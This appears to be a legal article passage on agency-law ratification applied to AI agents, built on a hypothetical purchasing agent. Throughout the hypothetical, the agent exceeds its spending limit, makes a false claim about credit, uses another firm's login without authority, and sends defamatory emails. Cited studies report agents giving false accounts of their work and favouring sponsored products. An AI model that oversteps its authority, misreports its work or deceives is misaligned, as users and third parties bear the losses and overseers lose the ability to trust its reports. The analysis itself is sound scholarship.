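Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, a person can ratify an act by conduct that justifies a reasonable assumption of consent. The manager's behavior therefore matters more than her private thoughts. If she moves S's parts from the loading dock into a storeroom, she may only want to keep them out of the rain, but having them fitted into the firm's machines is hard to explain except as a decision to keep them.

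Silence is weaker evidence of consent than keeping the benefit, because people stay silent for many reasons. According to the Restatement's comments, failing to object can ratify an act when the person has notice that others are likely to read silence as consent. DeMott gives the example of a principal who has dealt with the third party through the same agent before. If the firm had paid for three earlier orders above the limit without objecting, S could reasonably expect it to object if it didn't want the fourth. But S might not need ratification in that case, since DeMott notes that such a pattern can itself create actual or apparent authority.

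R has no such history with the firm, so it could infer little from the firm's silence. A court in Texas held in 1891 that "even satisfaction at the commission of the wrong" was not ratification unless the defendant had also done something to adopt it. South African law may be the most protective of principals. DeMott reports that a principal's conduct counts as ratification there only when consent is the sole reasonable interpretation of it.

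Keeping a benefit is usually better evidence of consent than silence, and plaintiffs often have both. In the New York case *Khaghan v Mehdizadeh*, a trustee learned of a sale, texted one of the defendants "great news on the sale" and "Mazel Tov", then accepted the proceeds and did not object. The court held that all this together ratified the sale. In the United States, England and France, a principal can ratify without telling anyone outside its own organization, so S could rely on an internal email in which the manager told a colleague to keep the parts. German law requires the principal to tell the agent or the third party.

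A court cannot infer consent from keeping a benefit if the principal never received one. The Commercial Division Blog (2017) describes a New York appeal in which someone had signed an escrow agreement in a title insurer's name without authority. The insurer showed that it had received no benefit from the agreement, and the court found no implied ratification.

Some states have written the rule about benefits into their codes. Under section 2310 of California's Civil Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a person can ratify by "accepting or retaining the benefit of the act, with notice thereof". This works only where spoken permission would have been enough to authorize the act. If the law required written authority, as it does for mortgaging land, the ratification normally has to be in writing too.

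The Louisiana Legislature's *Art. 1843. Ratification* (1984) is narrower than California's statute. It provides that tacit ratification results when a person who knows of "an obligation incurred on his behalf by another" accepts its benefit. S's order fits this wording, but the use of R's login does not, because the AI agent incurred no obligation to R on the firm's behalf. The article also mentions only accepting a benefit, while California's statute adds retaining it. If the firm took delivery on Monday and learned the facts on Friday, S could more easily argue in California that keeping the parts over the weekend was ratification.

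### Cashing the checks while objecting

A user might keep the output but protest the agent's unauthorized actions to avoid ratifying them. The Texas Supreme Court split five to four in a similar case in 2021.

Margaret Strickhausen owned half the mineral rights under a tract of land in Texas. Her lease forbade the oil company BPX to pool her tract with others without her "express written consent". Pooling would spread production and royalties across all the tracts. BPX pooled hers anyway, drilled a well that ran under several properties and then asked her to approve the pooling. Her attorney pointed to the lease and began negotiating. In February 2013, BPX sent her a royalty check for $249,901.73, calculated as if the pooling were valid. Her attorney offered to ratify the pooling in exchange for a $300,000 bonus and other terms. BPX did not accept the offer, but she deposited the check and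 went on depositing monthly checks that eventually came to more than $700,000.

In *BPX Operating Company v. Margaret Ann Strickhausen*, the trial court held that Strickhausen had ratified the pooling. Blacklock, writing for the majority, disagreed that the checks settled the matter. A party claiming implied ratification must point to conduct that clearly shows an intention to ratify, and under the Restatement's comments, "conduct that can be otherwise explained" may not be enough. Strickhausen had another explanation, because BPX owed her large royalties with or without pooling. BPX estimated her share at 25.03% with pooling and 23.70% without it. BPX also knew, when it sent the checks, that she objected.

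Boyd, dissenting in the same case, relied on an older version of the Restatement, under which keeping a benefit counts as affirmance "at the election of the other party" even if the principal repudiates the act. On that view, BPX could choose to treat the deposits as consent, whatever Strickhausen had said. Boyd also doubted that she had kept objecting. He found no evidence that BPX had heard from her or her attorney in the year and a half before she sued, while she kept depositing checks.

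The majority seems to have the stronger argument on the facts it accepted. It would be odd to make someone refuse money she is owed to preserve an objection the other side already knows about. But its reasoning would not help a firm that emailed S to reject the order and then used the parts. The firm had no right to the parts without the order, and even the majority agreed that a person's actions can sometimes override her protests.

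### The client and the compensation fund

Siener's case also concerned the source of a benefit. His attorney stole his settlement money, and Siener later received and kept $25,000 from the Colorado Supreme Court's Attorneys' Fund for Client Protection, a last resort for clients who cannot recover their losses elsewhere. The defendants argued that he had ratified the settlement by keeping that payment, by basing his claim to the fund on the settlement, and by failing to repudiate it.

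In *George J. Siener v. Joyce Zeff*, Davidson (2008) held that none of these arguments justified ending the case without a trial. The fund paid Siener because his attorney had stolen from him, and nobody had shown that he knew taking its money might settle his injury claim. Suing on an unauthorized deal can ratify it, but Siener's claim to the fund was not a lawsuit against the attorney or the insurer. As for repudiation, Siener had told the insurer that the settlement was unauthorized and that he meant to pursue his claims. He had no attorney when he applied to the fund, and nothing showed that he knew he could reject the settlement.

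Some evidence weighed against Siener. In an affidavit he had called the stolen money "my portion of the settlement proceeds", and when he reopened his lawsuit he did not tell the trial court about the fund's payment. The appeals court therefore sent the question of ratification back to the trial court. If Siener had not ratified the settlement, he could continue his lawsuit only by putting the $25,000 into an escrow account until the case ended. This kept him from spending the settlement money while he asked the court to disregard the settlement.

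The result would probably have been different if he had kept money that the insurer had paid him directly. In *Henderson v. Cummings*, an Illinois case from 1867, an attorney made an unauthorized compromise and his clients kept what the other side had paid. Breese held that once the clients knew the facts, they had to offer the money back if they wanted to reject the compromise. *Lemley v. Lemley*, as summarized by LexPlug, also went against the person who kept the benefit. Under a settlement, the other party had withdrawn a notice of litigation against her property, which let her sell it at a large profit, and she had not promptly repudiated the settlement.

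*Siener* could help people who use AI agents avoid ratifying their agents' unauthorized acts. Davidson required a principal to know not only the facts but also that accepting the benefit would ratify the act, or that rejecting it was possible. The opinion cites decisions from the District of Columbia and Maryland that also require knowledge of the right to reject. The court was unwilling to assume that Siener knew this, partly because no Colorado appellate court had decided a similar case. Someone whose AI agent bought the wrong thing could point out that no court has yet applied ratification to AI agents. That argument might work for a shopper, but a company with its own legal department would have more trouble with it. Few courts are likely to let businesses avoid ratification indefinitely by pleading ignorance of agency law.

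### Benefits that cannot go back

In *Wing v. Lederer* (Illinois Appellate Court, 1966), a tree surgeon sued a property owner for $500. The owner had authorized Novera only to recommend someone, but Novera hired the tree surgeon himself. The owner found out after the work was finished. According to LexPlug's summary, the court held that the owner had not ratified the hiring, because nobody could undo the work and he had no real choice about keeping its benefit.

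A principal can still be bound after the benefit is gone. *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues* (Wright, 1972) concerned a woman whose husband had forged her name on a $75,000 promissory note, secured by her property, to finance a supermarket. Joyce Rakestraw learned of the forgery within days of endorsing the lender's check. An attorney advised her to report it, but she didn't. Instead she claimed to own the supermarket, asked for stock in the company and went to the market "every single day". She sought damages from her husband and his associate Rodrigues, who had helped get the forged deed notarized, only after the business and the marriage had failed and the lender had sued her three years later.

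She argued that her acceptance had not been voluntary because the business had already spent the loan when she found out about the forgery. The California Supreme Court replied that she could have told the lender even if she could not return the money. It held that she had ratified the transaction, which released Rodrigues from his liability to her, and overturned the jury's $30,000 award.

The two cases are consistent if one distinguishes keeping a benefit from what the principal does next. The property owner's trees would look the same whatever he said about Novera. But Rakestraw could have rejected the loan and chose not to because she hoped to profit from the business.

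The *Rakestraw* court said that a principal does not adopt an act by doing something only because she has to minimize the damage it caused. DeMott gives an example from the Restatement in which an agent lends the principal's money without authority, the borrower becomes insolvent, and the principal files a claim in the bankruptcy to recover what she can. She has to treat the loan as real to file the claim, but doing so does not release the agent.

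Suppose the AI agent also canceled the firm's regular delivery, so the firm has to use S's parts or stop production. The firm could say it used the parts to limit its loss, but the Restatement's rule concerns claims between principal and agent, and S did not cause the shortage. S would still have a strong claim to be paid for the parts the firm chose to use.

### Rejecting what an AI agent produced

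Unused parts are the easiest output to reject. The manager would need to tell S promptly that the firm does not accept the order, stop anyone from using the parts and offer to return them. If the workshop had fitted some of them before anyone at the firm knew the facts, she could reject only the rest, and using any more would be new evidence of consent.

Software can be harder to return than it looks. Suppose a firm tells a coding agent to use only free components, but the agent accepts a $12,000-a-year license for a commercial component and merges it into the firm's product. An engineer can delete the component from the current version in a few minutes, but other code may have come to depend on it, and customers may be running copies that the firm cannot recall. Copies sold before anyone knew about the license resemble the finished tree work. Each later sale is a new choice to use the component,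 though a firm that told the licensor at once and needed three weeks to build a replacement could argue that it was only limiting its losses. Code that the AI agent wrote itself would not usually raise this problem, because no outsider supplied it.

The manager cannot return R's prices, because she has read them, but reading them before she knew about the login was not consent. She can delete the table from the firm's working files, keep the figures out of negotiations and have someone repeat the comparison using public prices. If R has threatened to sue, the firm's lawyers will need to preserve a copy as evidence, which is an innocent reason for keeping one. The firm would have no such reason for quoting R's member price to another supplier the following week.

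Money is simple to return, but a firm can easily keep it by accident. Suppose a customer owes a firm $10,000, and the AI agent that chases its unpaid invoices agrees without permission to take $7,000 in full settlement. The money arrives in the firm's bank account automatically. On the *BPX* majority's reasoning, the firm could keep the $7,000 and object to the settlement, because the customer owed at least that much. This is risky if the customer disputes the bill. Blacklock acknowledged an earlier Texas decision that a creditor who cashes a check offered as full payment of a disputed debt cannot claim that it is only part payment. The firm would be safer returning the money, or getting the customer's agreement to hold it in a separate account, much as the Colorado court required of Siener.

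### Paying for the benefit without accepting the deal

A principal who rejects the deal may still owe restitution, which means giving up the benefit or paying what it was worth. Under section 2.07 of the Restatement, this applies when an agent's action has unjustly enriched the principal at someone else's expense.

Suppose the firm honestly used all of S's parts before it learned of the order, and a court finds neither authority nor ratification. If the parts were worth $7,000 on the open market, S could claim about that much, rather than the $8,000 price. S also could not enforce other terms the AI agent had accepted, such as a commitment to buy more parts every quarter.

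US government officials often order things they have no authority to buy, and whether the supplier gets paid can depend on whether the government benefited. In *McGraw-Hill Information Systems Company* (1984), the GAO, the federal auditor, considered a claim for $92,954.25 by a company that had supplied services at an agency employee's unauthorized request. It allowed payment because the agency could lawfully have bought the services and had accepted their benefit, the company had acted in good faith, and the amount was reasonable. In the GAO's *Cyber-Synectics Group, Inc* (1980), a company had supplied $64,909.56 of unauthorized computer services to the commission investigating the Three Mile Island nuclear accident. The company recovered nothing because the government had received no benefit.

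These decisions are only a rough guide to private disputes. In another decision, the GAO required both a benefit and ratification by authorized officials before the government would pay for the value of services. A private supplier, by contrast, would normally seek restitution because ratification had failed.

Restitution would probably be worth little to R. R might recover the price of a membership, or perhaps the $500 the firm saved by using R's prices, but not the cost of investigating the intrusion. R would therefore have good reason to keep arguing for ratification.

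### Errors the user could have corrected

Many writers on shopping agents cite section 10 of UETA, the model statute on electronic contracts, as a way to undo mistaken purchases. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, individuals may avoid a transaction that an AI agent made if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and a company cannot remove this protection by contract.

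The statute's wording is narrower than this summary. Section 10(2) covers an error that an individual makes in dealing with "the electronic agent of another person". A shopper who types 100 instead of 1 at a store's automated checkout could rely on this section. A shopper whose own AI agent orders 100 mugs has made no error in dealing with the store's software, so a court would have to read the text more broadly than it is written to help her. The firm in the parts order could not rely on the section at all, because it is not an individual.

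An individual who qualifies must promptly tell the other party, on learning of the error, that she did not mean to be bound. She must also take reasonable steps to return what she received, or destroy it if the other party asks, and she must not have used it or gained any value from it. These conditions closely resemble what a principal must do to avoid implied ratification, so someone who unpacks the mugs and starts drinking from them would probably lose under either rule. Where section 10(2) does not apply, the ordinary law of mistake may still help.

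In *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025), Stern and Greenwood connect section 10 to ratification. They advise companies that offer shopping agents to let customers review and correct purchases, partly because this gives the company a strong argument for ratification. They write that a customer who could have corrected an error but chose not to has "arguably adopted the transaction as final".

Whether a customer's silence ratifies a purchase depends on when she can review it and what she sees. If a review screen appears before the purchase and she clicks "buy", she has authorized the order and there is nothing left to ratify. If the AI agent buys first and gives her a day to cancel, her silence comes after the act and could ratify it. But she can have the chance to correct a mistake without knowing about it. An alert reading "100 mugs, $2,400, cancel by 6 p.m. tomorrow" gives her the facts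 and warns her how others will interpret her silence, while a cancel button on an order page she never opens doesn't inform or warn her.

The international rules put less weight on what happens after the purchase. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 that generally attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it. The seller may not rely on an action if the seller knew or should have known that the user could not reasonably have expected it. The European Law Institute's rules on digital assistants also start by attributing an assistant's actions to the consumer who uses it. If S had no reason to suspect a mistake, the firm would be bound when the AI agent placed the order, and the firm's later silence would not matter.

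### How long the user has

Stern and Greenwood ask how much time a user should get to review what an AI agent bought. American law sets no general deadline in days, and courts look at the circumstances. Three years was far too long for Rakestraw, who knew the facts within days. But a firm that learns of an unwanted delivery on Friday evening could surely wait until Monday to object. The time should probably be shorter for goods that spoil or change quickly in price.

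DeMott reports that Belgian law sets no time limit for ratifying, though a long silence can amount to ratification, and that English law allows a reasonable time. Under Dutch law, anyone with an interest in the matter can give the principal a reasonable deadline, after which the principal can no longer ratify.

Silence after a third party's demand has nearly the opposite effect in German and American law. Suppose S writes to the firm, "Your software ordered these parts. Please confirm," and nobody answers. In Germany, two weeks of silence counts as a refusal, and the order lapses. In the United States, the letter gives the firm notice that S expects it to object if it does not accept the order, so its silence helps S prove ratification, especially if the firm still has the parts. An earlier version of the Principles of European Contract Law treated silence after a demand as ratification,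 but a later one treated it as refusal.

Under the German rule, an unread email cannot create a contract. This helps users of AI agents, especially firms whose software deals with hundreds of suppliers. The American rule better protects a supplier that has already shipped goods, and it is fair to expect a firm that lets software place orders to have someone read the replies.

Instead of waiting for an answer, S can withdraw before the firm ratifies. Section 4.05 of the Restatement gives S this right, and also bars ratification once circumstances have changed so much that holding the third party to the deal would be unfair. S could apparently withdraw even if it had known from the start that the AI agent was over its limit. German law allows withdrawal only if the third party did not know the agent lacked authority. Under Dutch law, withdrawing to get a better deal elsewhere may have no effect.

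The American right to withdraw has a weakness, because the firm can ratify without telling S. If the manager had emailed a colleague on Tuesday to keep the parts and S withdrew on Wednesday, the firm could produce the email and argue that S was already bound. If the price of parts had fallen, the firm could instead withhold the email, and S might never learn of it without suing.

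## Whether a user can keep the result and disown the steps

Suppose S does not withdraw, and the purchasing manager decides that the firm wants the parts. But she would rather pay $5,000 than $8,000, and she does not want the firm to be responsible for the AI agent's false claim about the firm's credit.

Agency law does not let her keep the result and disown the steps. Under section 4.07 of the Restatement, a ratification takes effect only if it covers the whole of an act, contract or other single transaction. California's version, enacted in 1872 and reproduced in the California Civil Code's *Section 2311* (2011), reads, "Ratification of part of an indivisible transaction is a ratification of the whole." If the manager writes to S that the firm will take the parts for $5,000, she has ratified nothing under the Restatement, and S can treat her letter as a new offer. Read literally, California's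 statute might instead bind the firm to pay $8,000, though a court there could also see the letter as an offer. The difference probably matters only until the firm uses the parts, because using them would normally ratify the order under either rule.

DeMott points out that if consent were all that mattered, a principal could ratify as much or as little as she liked. The manager has consented only to paying $5,000. But S never agreed to sell $8,000 of parts for $5,000, and partial ratification would force S to do so. It would also make the principal's option more valuable, since she could wait to see which terms turned out well and keep only those.

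The rule can be hard on a principal who has done nothing wrong. In *Navrides v. Zurich Ins. Co* (Sullivan, 1971), a California Supreme Court case, Audrey Navrides had turned down a $9,000 settlement of her injury claim. Her attorney told the insurer she had accepted it, forged her signature on a release and collected a draft (a kind of check) payable to both of them. Someone, probably the attorney, forged her endorsement and cashed the draft. She received nothing, so she sued the insurer for the $9,000.

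The court held that by suing for the settlement money, she had ratified the settlement, including her attorney's authority to make it and to receive the payment. The insurer's payment to the attorney therefore counted as payment to her. The court said that a principal is allowed to approve a transaction only as it happened, "not to reconstruct it to suit his present needs". Similarly, the firm cannot enforce S's promise to deliver while rejecting the price S was promised in return.

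Dutch law is more flexible. DeMott reports that a third party there may have to accept a partial ratification when this fits its duty to limit its own losses. If the firm offered to keep $5,000 of parts and S could easily resell the rest, a Dutch court might expect S to agree. S would still have a claim against the agent for whatever the firm rejected, but would bear the risk that the agent could not pay. An AI agent can never pay, so the exception would be unfair to S unless the firm or the developer covered the shortfall.

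### The false claim about credit

Suppose S normally makes new customers pay in advance, and shipped the parts on 60 days' credit only because the AI agent said the firm's credit was approved. According to comment b to section 4.07, which DeMott quotes, a principal who ratifies a contract also accepts the legal consequences of the statements that persuaded the other side to agree. If the manager knows about the false claim and keeps the parts, the firm cannot dismiss the claim as the software's mistake. S could then use the ordinary remedies for misrepresentation, such as canceling the sale or seeking damages for a loss the claim caused.

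An older treatise applies the same idea to physical damage. In an example from Chest of Books' *Authorization By Ratification*, someone without authority sells and delivers coal on a principal's behalf and breaks the customer's window while unloading it. The principal ratifies the sale and delivery by accepting the price, and so becomes liable for the window too.

The principal still has to know the material facts. Chest of Books' *What Amounts To Ratification* describes a company whose agent promised an employee both wages and the rent on his house. Paying the wages did not ratify the promise about the rent, because the company did not know about it. The business in the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Froug, Smulian & Co. v. Outcault Advertising Company* (1914) had to honor terms it had not seen, but it knew there was a contract. The company that paid the wages may have had no reason to suspect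 a second promise.

The manager may likewise know the price but not know that the AI agent made a claim about credit. Her ignorance could prevent the firm from ratifying the order, but it does not entitle the firm to a better deal. Once she learns of the claim, she must either accept the order along with the claim or reject the order and offer to return any unused parts.

### Where one transaction ends

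A rule about whole transactions is only useful if people can tell where a transaction begins and ends. In an hour's work on the parts order, the AI agent might open 200 web pages, log in to R's site, write to six suppliers and buy from one of them. The user gave one instruction and may receive one report, so the whole run can look like one transaction.

That would produce strange results. If a company's AI agent made thousands of purchases in one run, the company could knowingly keep one box of screws and thereby ratify every other unauthorized purchase it knew about, including those it was trying to return. Courts have drawn narrower boundaries in cases on human agents, and those cases suggest at least three ways to decide whether keeping S's parts also ratifies the use of R's login.

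The best-supported test is whether both steps involved the same third party. In *Navrides*, Sullivan emphasized in a footnote that the client had ratified the entire transaction between her attorney and the insurer. The client had not necessarily ratified the forged endorsement, which came later and involved a bank. This test also fits the reason for the rule. Separating the price from the parts would change S's bargain, but separating R's login from the parts would change nothing for S, and R never made a bargain. Keeping the parts would therefore ratify the false claim about credit but not the login.

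R would prefer to ask whether the login was a means of getting the parts. Its best authority is *Rakestraw v. Rodrigues*, the case of the wife whose husband forged her name to get a loan. Rodrigues had told a notary that he saw her sign the deed securing it. Although the notary was not the lender, Wright held that the wife, by ratifying part of the transaction, had ratified all of it, including what Rodrigues did. R could argue that its login was a step in ordering the parts, just as the notary's stamp was a step in getting the loan.

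Two differences weaken the comparison. The notarized deed was part of the security the lender received, whereas S would have sold the parts whether or not the AI agent had seen R's prices. *Rakestraw* also decided only that the wife had lost her claim against Rodrigues, not whether an outsider such as the notary could have sued her. R's argument would be stronger if the AI agent had quoted R's member prices to S to get a discount, because the login would then have helped produce the terms the firm accepted.

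A court could instead ask whether the firm can give up one benefit and keep the other. The word "indivisible" in California's statute gives this approach some support. The firm could delete the price comparison and keep the parts, or give up the parts and keep the comparison. This suggests there were two transactions. But applying the word to an AI agent's run is an extrapolation, and other statutes omit it. Section 199 of the Indian Contract Act, for example, doesn't mention divisibility or define a transaction.

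Courts have sometimes linked or separated steps where the connection or division was less obvious. *Volandri v. Hlobil* treated a promissory note as part of a ratified agreement because the agreement referred to it. In *Cooper v. Union Bank*, by contrast, the California Supreme Court treated the owner of a stolen check as ratifying only one of the transactions involving it. An owner who sues the bank that cashed the check on a forged endorsement approves that bank's collection of the money from the bank on which the check was drawn. The owner does not have to approve the payment to the forger, as Sullivan explained in *Navrides*, calling this "selective ratification". The rule belongs to the specialized law of checks, so it shows only that courts will sometimes separate steps if treating them as a whole would defeat a reasonable claim.

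Two steps are not one transaction merely because they involve the same third party. If the AI agent bought parts from S in March and a forklift in June, keeping the parts would not ratify the forklift purchase. The number of orders should not settle the question either, because software can divide a purchase in ways a human buyer would not. Suppose the AI agent sends S forty small orders within a minute, and S gives a discount based on the total. The firm should not be able to keep only the twenty cheapest lots at the discounted price, because S agreed to that price for all forty. If S had priced and shipped each order separately, with no discount, there would be much less reason to treat them as one transaction.

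Unlike the parts, the price comparison is connected to the login under all three approaches. The login involved R, the AI agent used it to obtain R's figures, and the firm cannot separate those figures from the access that produced them. A firm that knows what happened and keeps using R's prices cannot plausibly claim to accept the comparison but reject how the AI agent compiled it. Whether accepting it makes the firm liable to R is a separate question, because the login may be a wrong that nobody can ratify.

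### Whether the developer is released

Suppose the firm pays S $8,000 for parts it could have bought elsewhere for $7,000, then asks the developer for the $1,000 difference. A human buyer in the developer's position might have a complete defense, because ratification would normally release her, as it released Rodrigues. The developer could argue that the firm gave up its complaint about the spending limit when it kept the parts.

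The California Court of Appeal's *Chong v. Mardirossian Akaragian LLP* (2026) shows how much a principal can lose by ratifying. Christopher Chong was asleep in his car, which he had parked in the fast lane of a freeway, when a truck hit it. The crash left him paralyzed and with a severe brain injury. In May 2022, his law firm agreed to settle his claim for $6,015,000 without his specific approval. He dismissed the firm that summer because too little would be left for him after fees and insurers' claims, but in August, three days before the trial date, he accepted the settlement.

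Chong's retainer agreement gave the firm 45% of any settlement reached while it represented him, but only the reasonable value of its work if he dismissed it first. He argued that he had accepted the settlement because he had no real choice. The court disagreed, because he could have rejected it and gone to trial. His ratification related back to May, before the dismissal, so the firm was entitled to its full fee. The judgment was for about $2.76 million in fees, plus interest. A developer that charges a percentage of each purchase could make an argument similar to the firm's and claim its commission on the full $8,000.

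The California Court of Appeal required ratification to be "truly voluntary" before it could release an agent. The principal must know all about the transaction, have the power to undo it and choose not to. The agent is not released if the agent obtained the ratification by duress or misrepresentation, or if the principal ratified only to limit a loss that the agent had caused. Section 4.02 of the Restatement has a similar exception for avoiding a loss, and its example of the unauthorized loan to an insolvent borrower comes from *Pacific Vinegar & Pickle Works v. Smith* (1907). The court in that case also imagined an agent who sells wheat for 50 cents a bushel when the going price is a dollar. If the owner cannot cancel the sale, accepting the 50 cents may not release the agent. Chong could not use this exception because he could have refused the settlement and it had brought him money.

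The developer's defense therefore depends partly on whether the firm could have refused the parts. If S was a new supplier that had heard only from the AI agent, the manager could have sent the parts back, and her decision to keep them looks like Chong's. If the firm's account with S had given the AI agent apparent authority, S could have enforced the order whatever the manager did, and the firm is closer to the owner of the wheat. The defense would also fail under the tool view, because a user who was bound as soon as the software placed the order has nothing to ratify, so keeping the parts doesn't release the developer.

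A misleading report could defeat it too. In *Weiner v. Mullaney* (1943), which the Court of Appeal contrasted with Chong's case, an agent had not fully disclosed the facts of a stock transaction. By the time the principal learned them, she could no longer undo the transaction and could only salvage the remaining stock, so she had not released the agent. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, by Cheong, Hua and colleagues, describes AI agents as prone to giving incomplete or false accounts of their work. One of its examples is an agent that assured a researcher it had deleted certain names, although they were still in the session it was using. A developer should not benefit from a user's approval if its product misled the user about what she was approving.

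### Who the legal agent would be

The developer has an even more basic problem. Ratification releases the legal agent from liability, but the AI agent is software, which nobody could have sued. To be released, the developer would have to argue that it was itself the firm's legal agent.

*Mobley v. Workday* provides some support. In that case, job applicants sued a software vendor as the agent of the employers that used its screening tools. Frankfurt Kurnit considers the case significant because it suggests that a vendor can be directly liable under agency law. But the applicants used agency law to hold a vendor liable, whereas this developer would use it to escape liability. The decision also only let the claims go forward and did not concern a customer's claim against the vendor.

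A developer that called itself a legal agent to defeat a $1,000 claim might expose itself to much larger ones. In the American Law Institute's summary, a legal agent must stay within its authority, follow lawful instructions and act loyally for the principal's benefit. If the AI agent chose S because S paid the developer a commission, the firm's consent would excuse that disloyalty only if the developer had acted in good faith and disclosed the material facts. Such conflicts are a realistic concern. Cheong and colleagues describe tests of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.

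The developer may not even be the right kind of party to receive a release. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, describes developers as having persistent, extensive and obscured, though incomplete, influence over what an AI agent does for its user. Lee argues that agency law does not yet have adequate tools for such parties, but favors adapting it over abandoning it. If a developer is better understood as a second, hidden principal, the ordinary release does not fit, because it protects an agent from the principal the agent worked for. The firm's approval of an order would then be no reason to excuse a developer who had also been instructing the software.

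Several companies may also share control. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, distinguishes the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it, the one that builds a product around it and the user who gives it a task. It considers several ways of assigning the legal roles. In its example of a literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch authors' books, it finds only one plausible arrangement, in which the agency, as service provider, is the legal agent and takes full responsibility for the software. Cheong and colleagues make a very similar argument but conclude that none of the companies individually fits the role. On their account, no company could claim a release, whereas under the literary agency arrangement a service provider perhaps could, but only by accepting responsibility for everything the software did.

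Even if the developer were a legal agent, the release should cover only the complaint that it exceeded its authority. The firm might have a separate complaint, that the developer sold a product whose spending limit did not work. By keeping the parts, the firm accepts a purchase from S but does not concede that the limit worked. Frankfurt Kurnit expects plaintiffs to argue that an AI agent was defectively designed if, for example, it did not require human approval for high-stakes actions.

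Keeping the parts should still affect how much the firm can recover. If they were worth the full $8,000 and the firm needed them, it lost little or nothing from the agent's mistake. If they were worth $7,000 and the firm could easily have returned them, the developer could argue that the firm caused its own loss. These ordinary damages rules deal with the user who wants both the goods and a refund, without treating her keeping the goods as forgiveness for a faulty product.

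DeMott's survey suggests that users would be safer in some other countries. English law lets a principal ratify for one purpose but not another, for example to preserve a claim against an agent who misbehaved. Reserving rights in France or Belgium has much the same effect. A manager in the United States could write to the developer that the firm is keeping the parts but not giving up its claims. The letter carries little risk, but it might not prevent a release if a court treated the developer as a legal agent and her choice as truly voluntary.

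### Terms of service

The contract between the firm and the developer will often matter more than these arguments. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that vendors can seek to disclaim liability, limit damages and make the customer responsible for legal compliance. They will probably also try to require human oversight, which would let a vendor blame a customer who had not checked the software's work. A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for the opposite terms, including a promise that the vendor will cover losses from unauthorized autonomous conduct. Individual users rarely have that power. *Agents Aren't Agents* observes that providers' terms of service often require arbitration, prevent class actions and cap what the providers owe.

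If a valid clause caps the developer's liability at the firm's last month of fees, the developer hardly needs to prove ratification. The cap would not affect R, because R never agreed to it. Frankfurt Kurnit adds that courts may scrutinize disclaimers by a company that in practice designed or controlled the AI agent.

*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can force users to approve an AI agent's actions afterwards, "reframing harmful outcomes as the user's own decision". Suppose the firm can download its price comparison only after clicking a button marked "I approve all actions taken to complete this task". The developer would have a record of express approval covering the whole run. But if the screen did not mention R's login, the click would prove very little about what the firm knew. If the firm had already paid for the comparison, it could also question how voluntary the click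 was.

Blanket approval in advance is a greater risk for users. If the developer's terms provide that the customer authorizes everything the AI agent does, S might argue that the $8,000 order was authorized from the start. S need not have seen the terms before the sale, because actual authority depends on what the principal communicated to the agent, not on what the third party knew. The firm's best answer is that it later set a specific $5,000 limit, and that nobody could reasonably read standard terms written for every customer as canceling that limit.

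## Whether hacking, defamation and other wrongs can be ratified

Even if keeping R's prices means accepting the login used to obtain them, that helps R only if a principal can ratify a wrong as well as a contract.

American law generally allows such wrongs to be ratified. Under section 7.04 of the Restatement, a principal who ratifies an agent's tort can be liable for it. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a car dealer congratulates a salesperson on a defamatory broadcast. That approval makes the dealer liable to the person defamed, even if the broadcast led to no sales.

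Many other legal systems seem to use ratification only for contracts. DeMott connects American law's wider use of ratification to the scope of its agency law, which has long covered employers' responsibility for torts as well as agreements. She suggests this may also explain why American principals can ratify without telling anyone outside the organization, since an employer who approves of an employee's tort is unlikely to tell the victim.

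If the firm keeps R's prices, it might ratify the login and become liable for it. The firm's approval would not make the login lawful. Using the prices could also be a new wrong, even if nobody had ratified the login.

### Congratulating a program

Suppose the AI agent also emails several suppliers, falsely claiming that R sells counterfeit parts. The purchasing manager reads the email and types "great work" into the chat window. She has done what the car dealer did, except that she praised a program. Her praise could still be evidence of approval, but people often thank AI agents out of habit, so a court would need to know whether she was responding to that email. If she honestly believed that R sold counterfeits, she did not know a material fact and would have a good argument that she did not ratify the email.

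What the manager has ratified is less clear if the program had no knowledge or intention in the legal sense. Section 7.04 may help R, because it also covers conduct that would have been a tort if the principal had done it. If the manager had sent the email herself, knowing it was false, she would have defamed R. R could argue that her later approval puts the firm in the same position.

The firm would reply that nobody there knew about the email when the AI agent sent it. Section 7.04 does not settle whether a court should judge the firm by what it knew then or by what it knew when it approved the email. R can point out that ratification treats an act as authorized from the start, and that someone who authorizes a false statement knowing it is false has the necessary state of mind. This is a reasonable extension of the rule, but it uses the fiction that the firm authorized the email from the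 start to support a second fiction, that the firm knew then that the statement was false. A court might prefer to hold the firm liable only for what its people did after they learned of the email.

California's rules for employees would help R more. According to the Judicial Council of California, a plaintiff who sues an employer over an employee's tort need not prove that the employee purported to act for the employer. In *Ventura v. ABM Industries* (2012), the court also rejected the employer's argument that the judge should have told jurors to look for a benefit. Courts often find ratification in such cases when an employer fails to investigate or respond to a complaint of an intentional tort. If courts extended these rules to AI agents, R could write to the firm about the login and treat a failure to respond as evidence of approval.

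Extending this rule to AI agents would need some justification, because an employer that ignores a complaint of assault leaves a person it chose and can dismiss in a position to do it again. An AI agent with access to stray passwords presents a similar danger, but the firm could fix this by changing the agent's access. A court should probably ask whether the firm did that rather than whether it stopped using the software.

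The firm could still object that R's $20,000 investigation is out of proportion to the $500 the firm saved. The car dealer could make the same complaint, since his congratulations did not cause the damage to the victim's reputation. The objection therefore applies to ratifying any tort, and American courts have largely accepted such disproportionate liability when the agent is human. They might hesitate to extend it to software, especially when a claim based on the firm's later use of the prices would be closer to what the firm chose.

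### Punitive damages

Ratifying an employee's tort can expose an employer to punitive damages even when it already owes the victim compensation. Punitive damages punish especially bad conduct and are paid in addition to compensation for the victim's loss. Courts disagree about when an employer should pay them for an employee's wrong, as a comment to section 7.03 of the Restatement of Agency discusses. Some courts impose them whenever the employer is vicariously liable, while others require some fault by the employer or its managers.

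Section 909 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a separate summary of tort law, takes the stricter approach. It allows punitive damages against a principal if the principal or a managerial agent authorized the act, recklessly employed or kept an unfit agent, or ratified or approved the act. It also allows them if the wrongdoer was a manager acting within the scope of employment.

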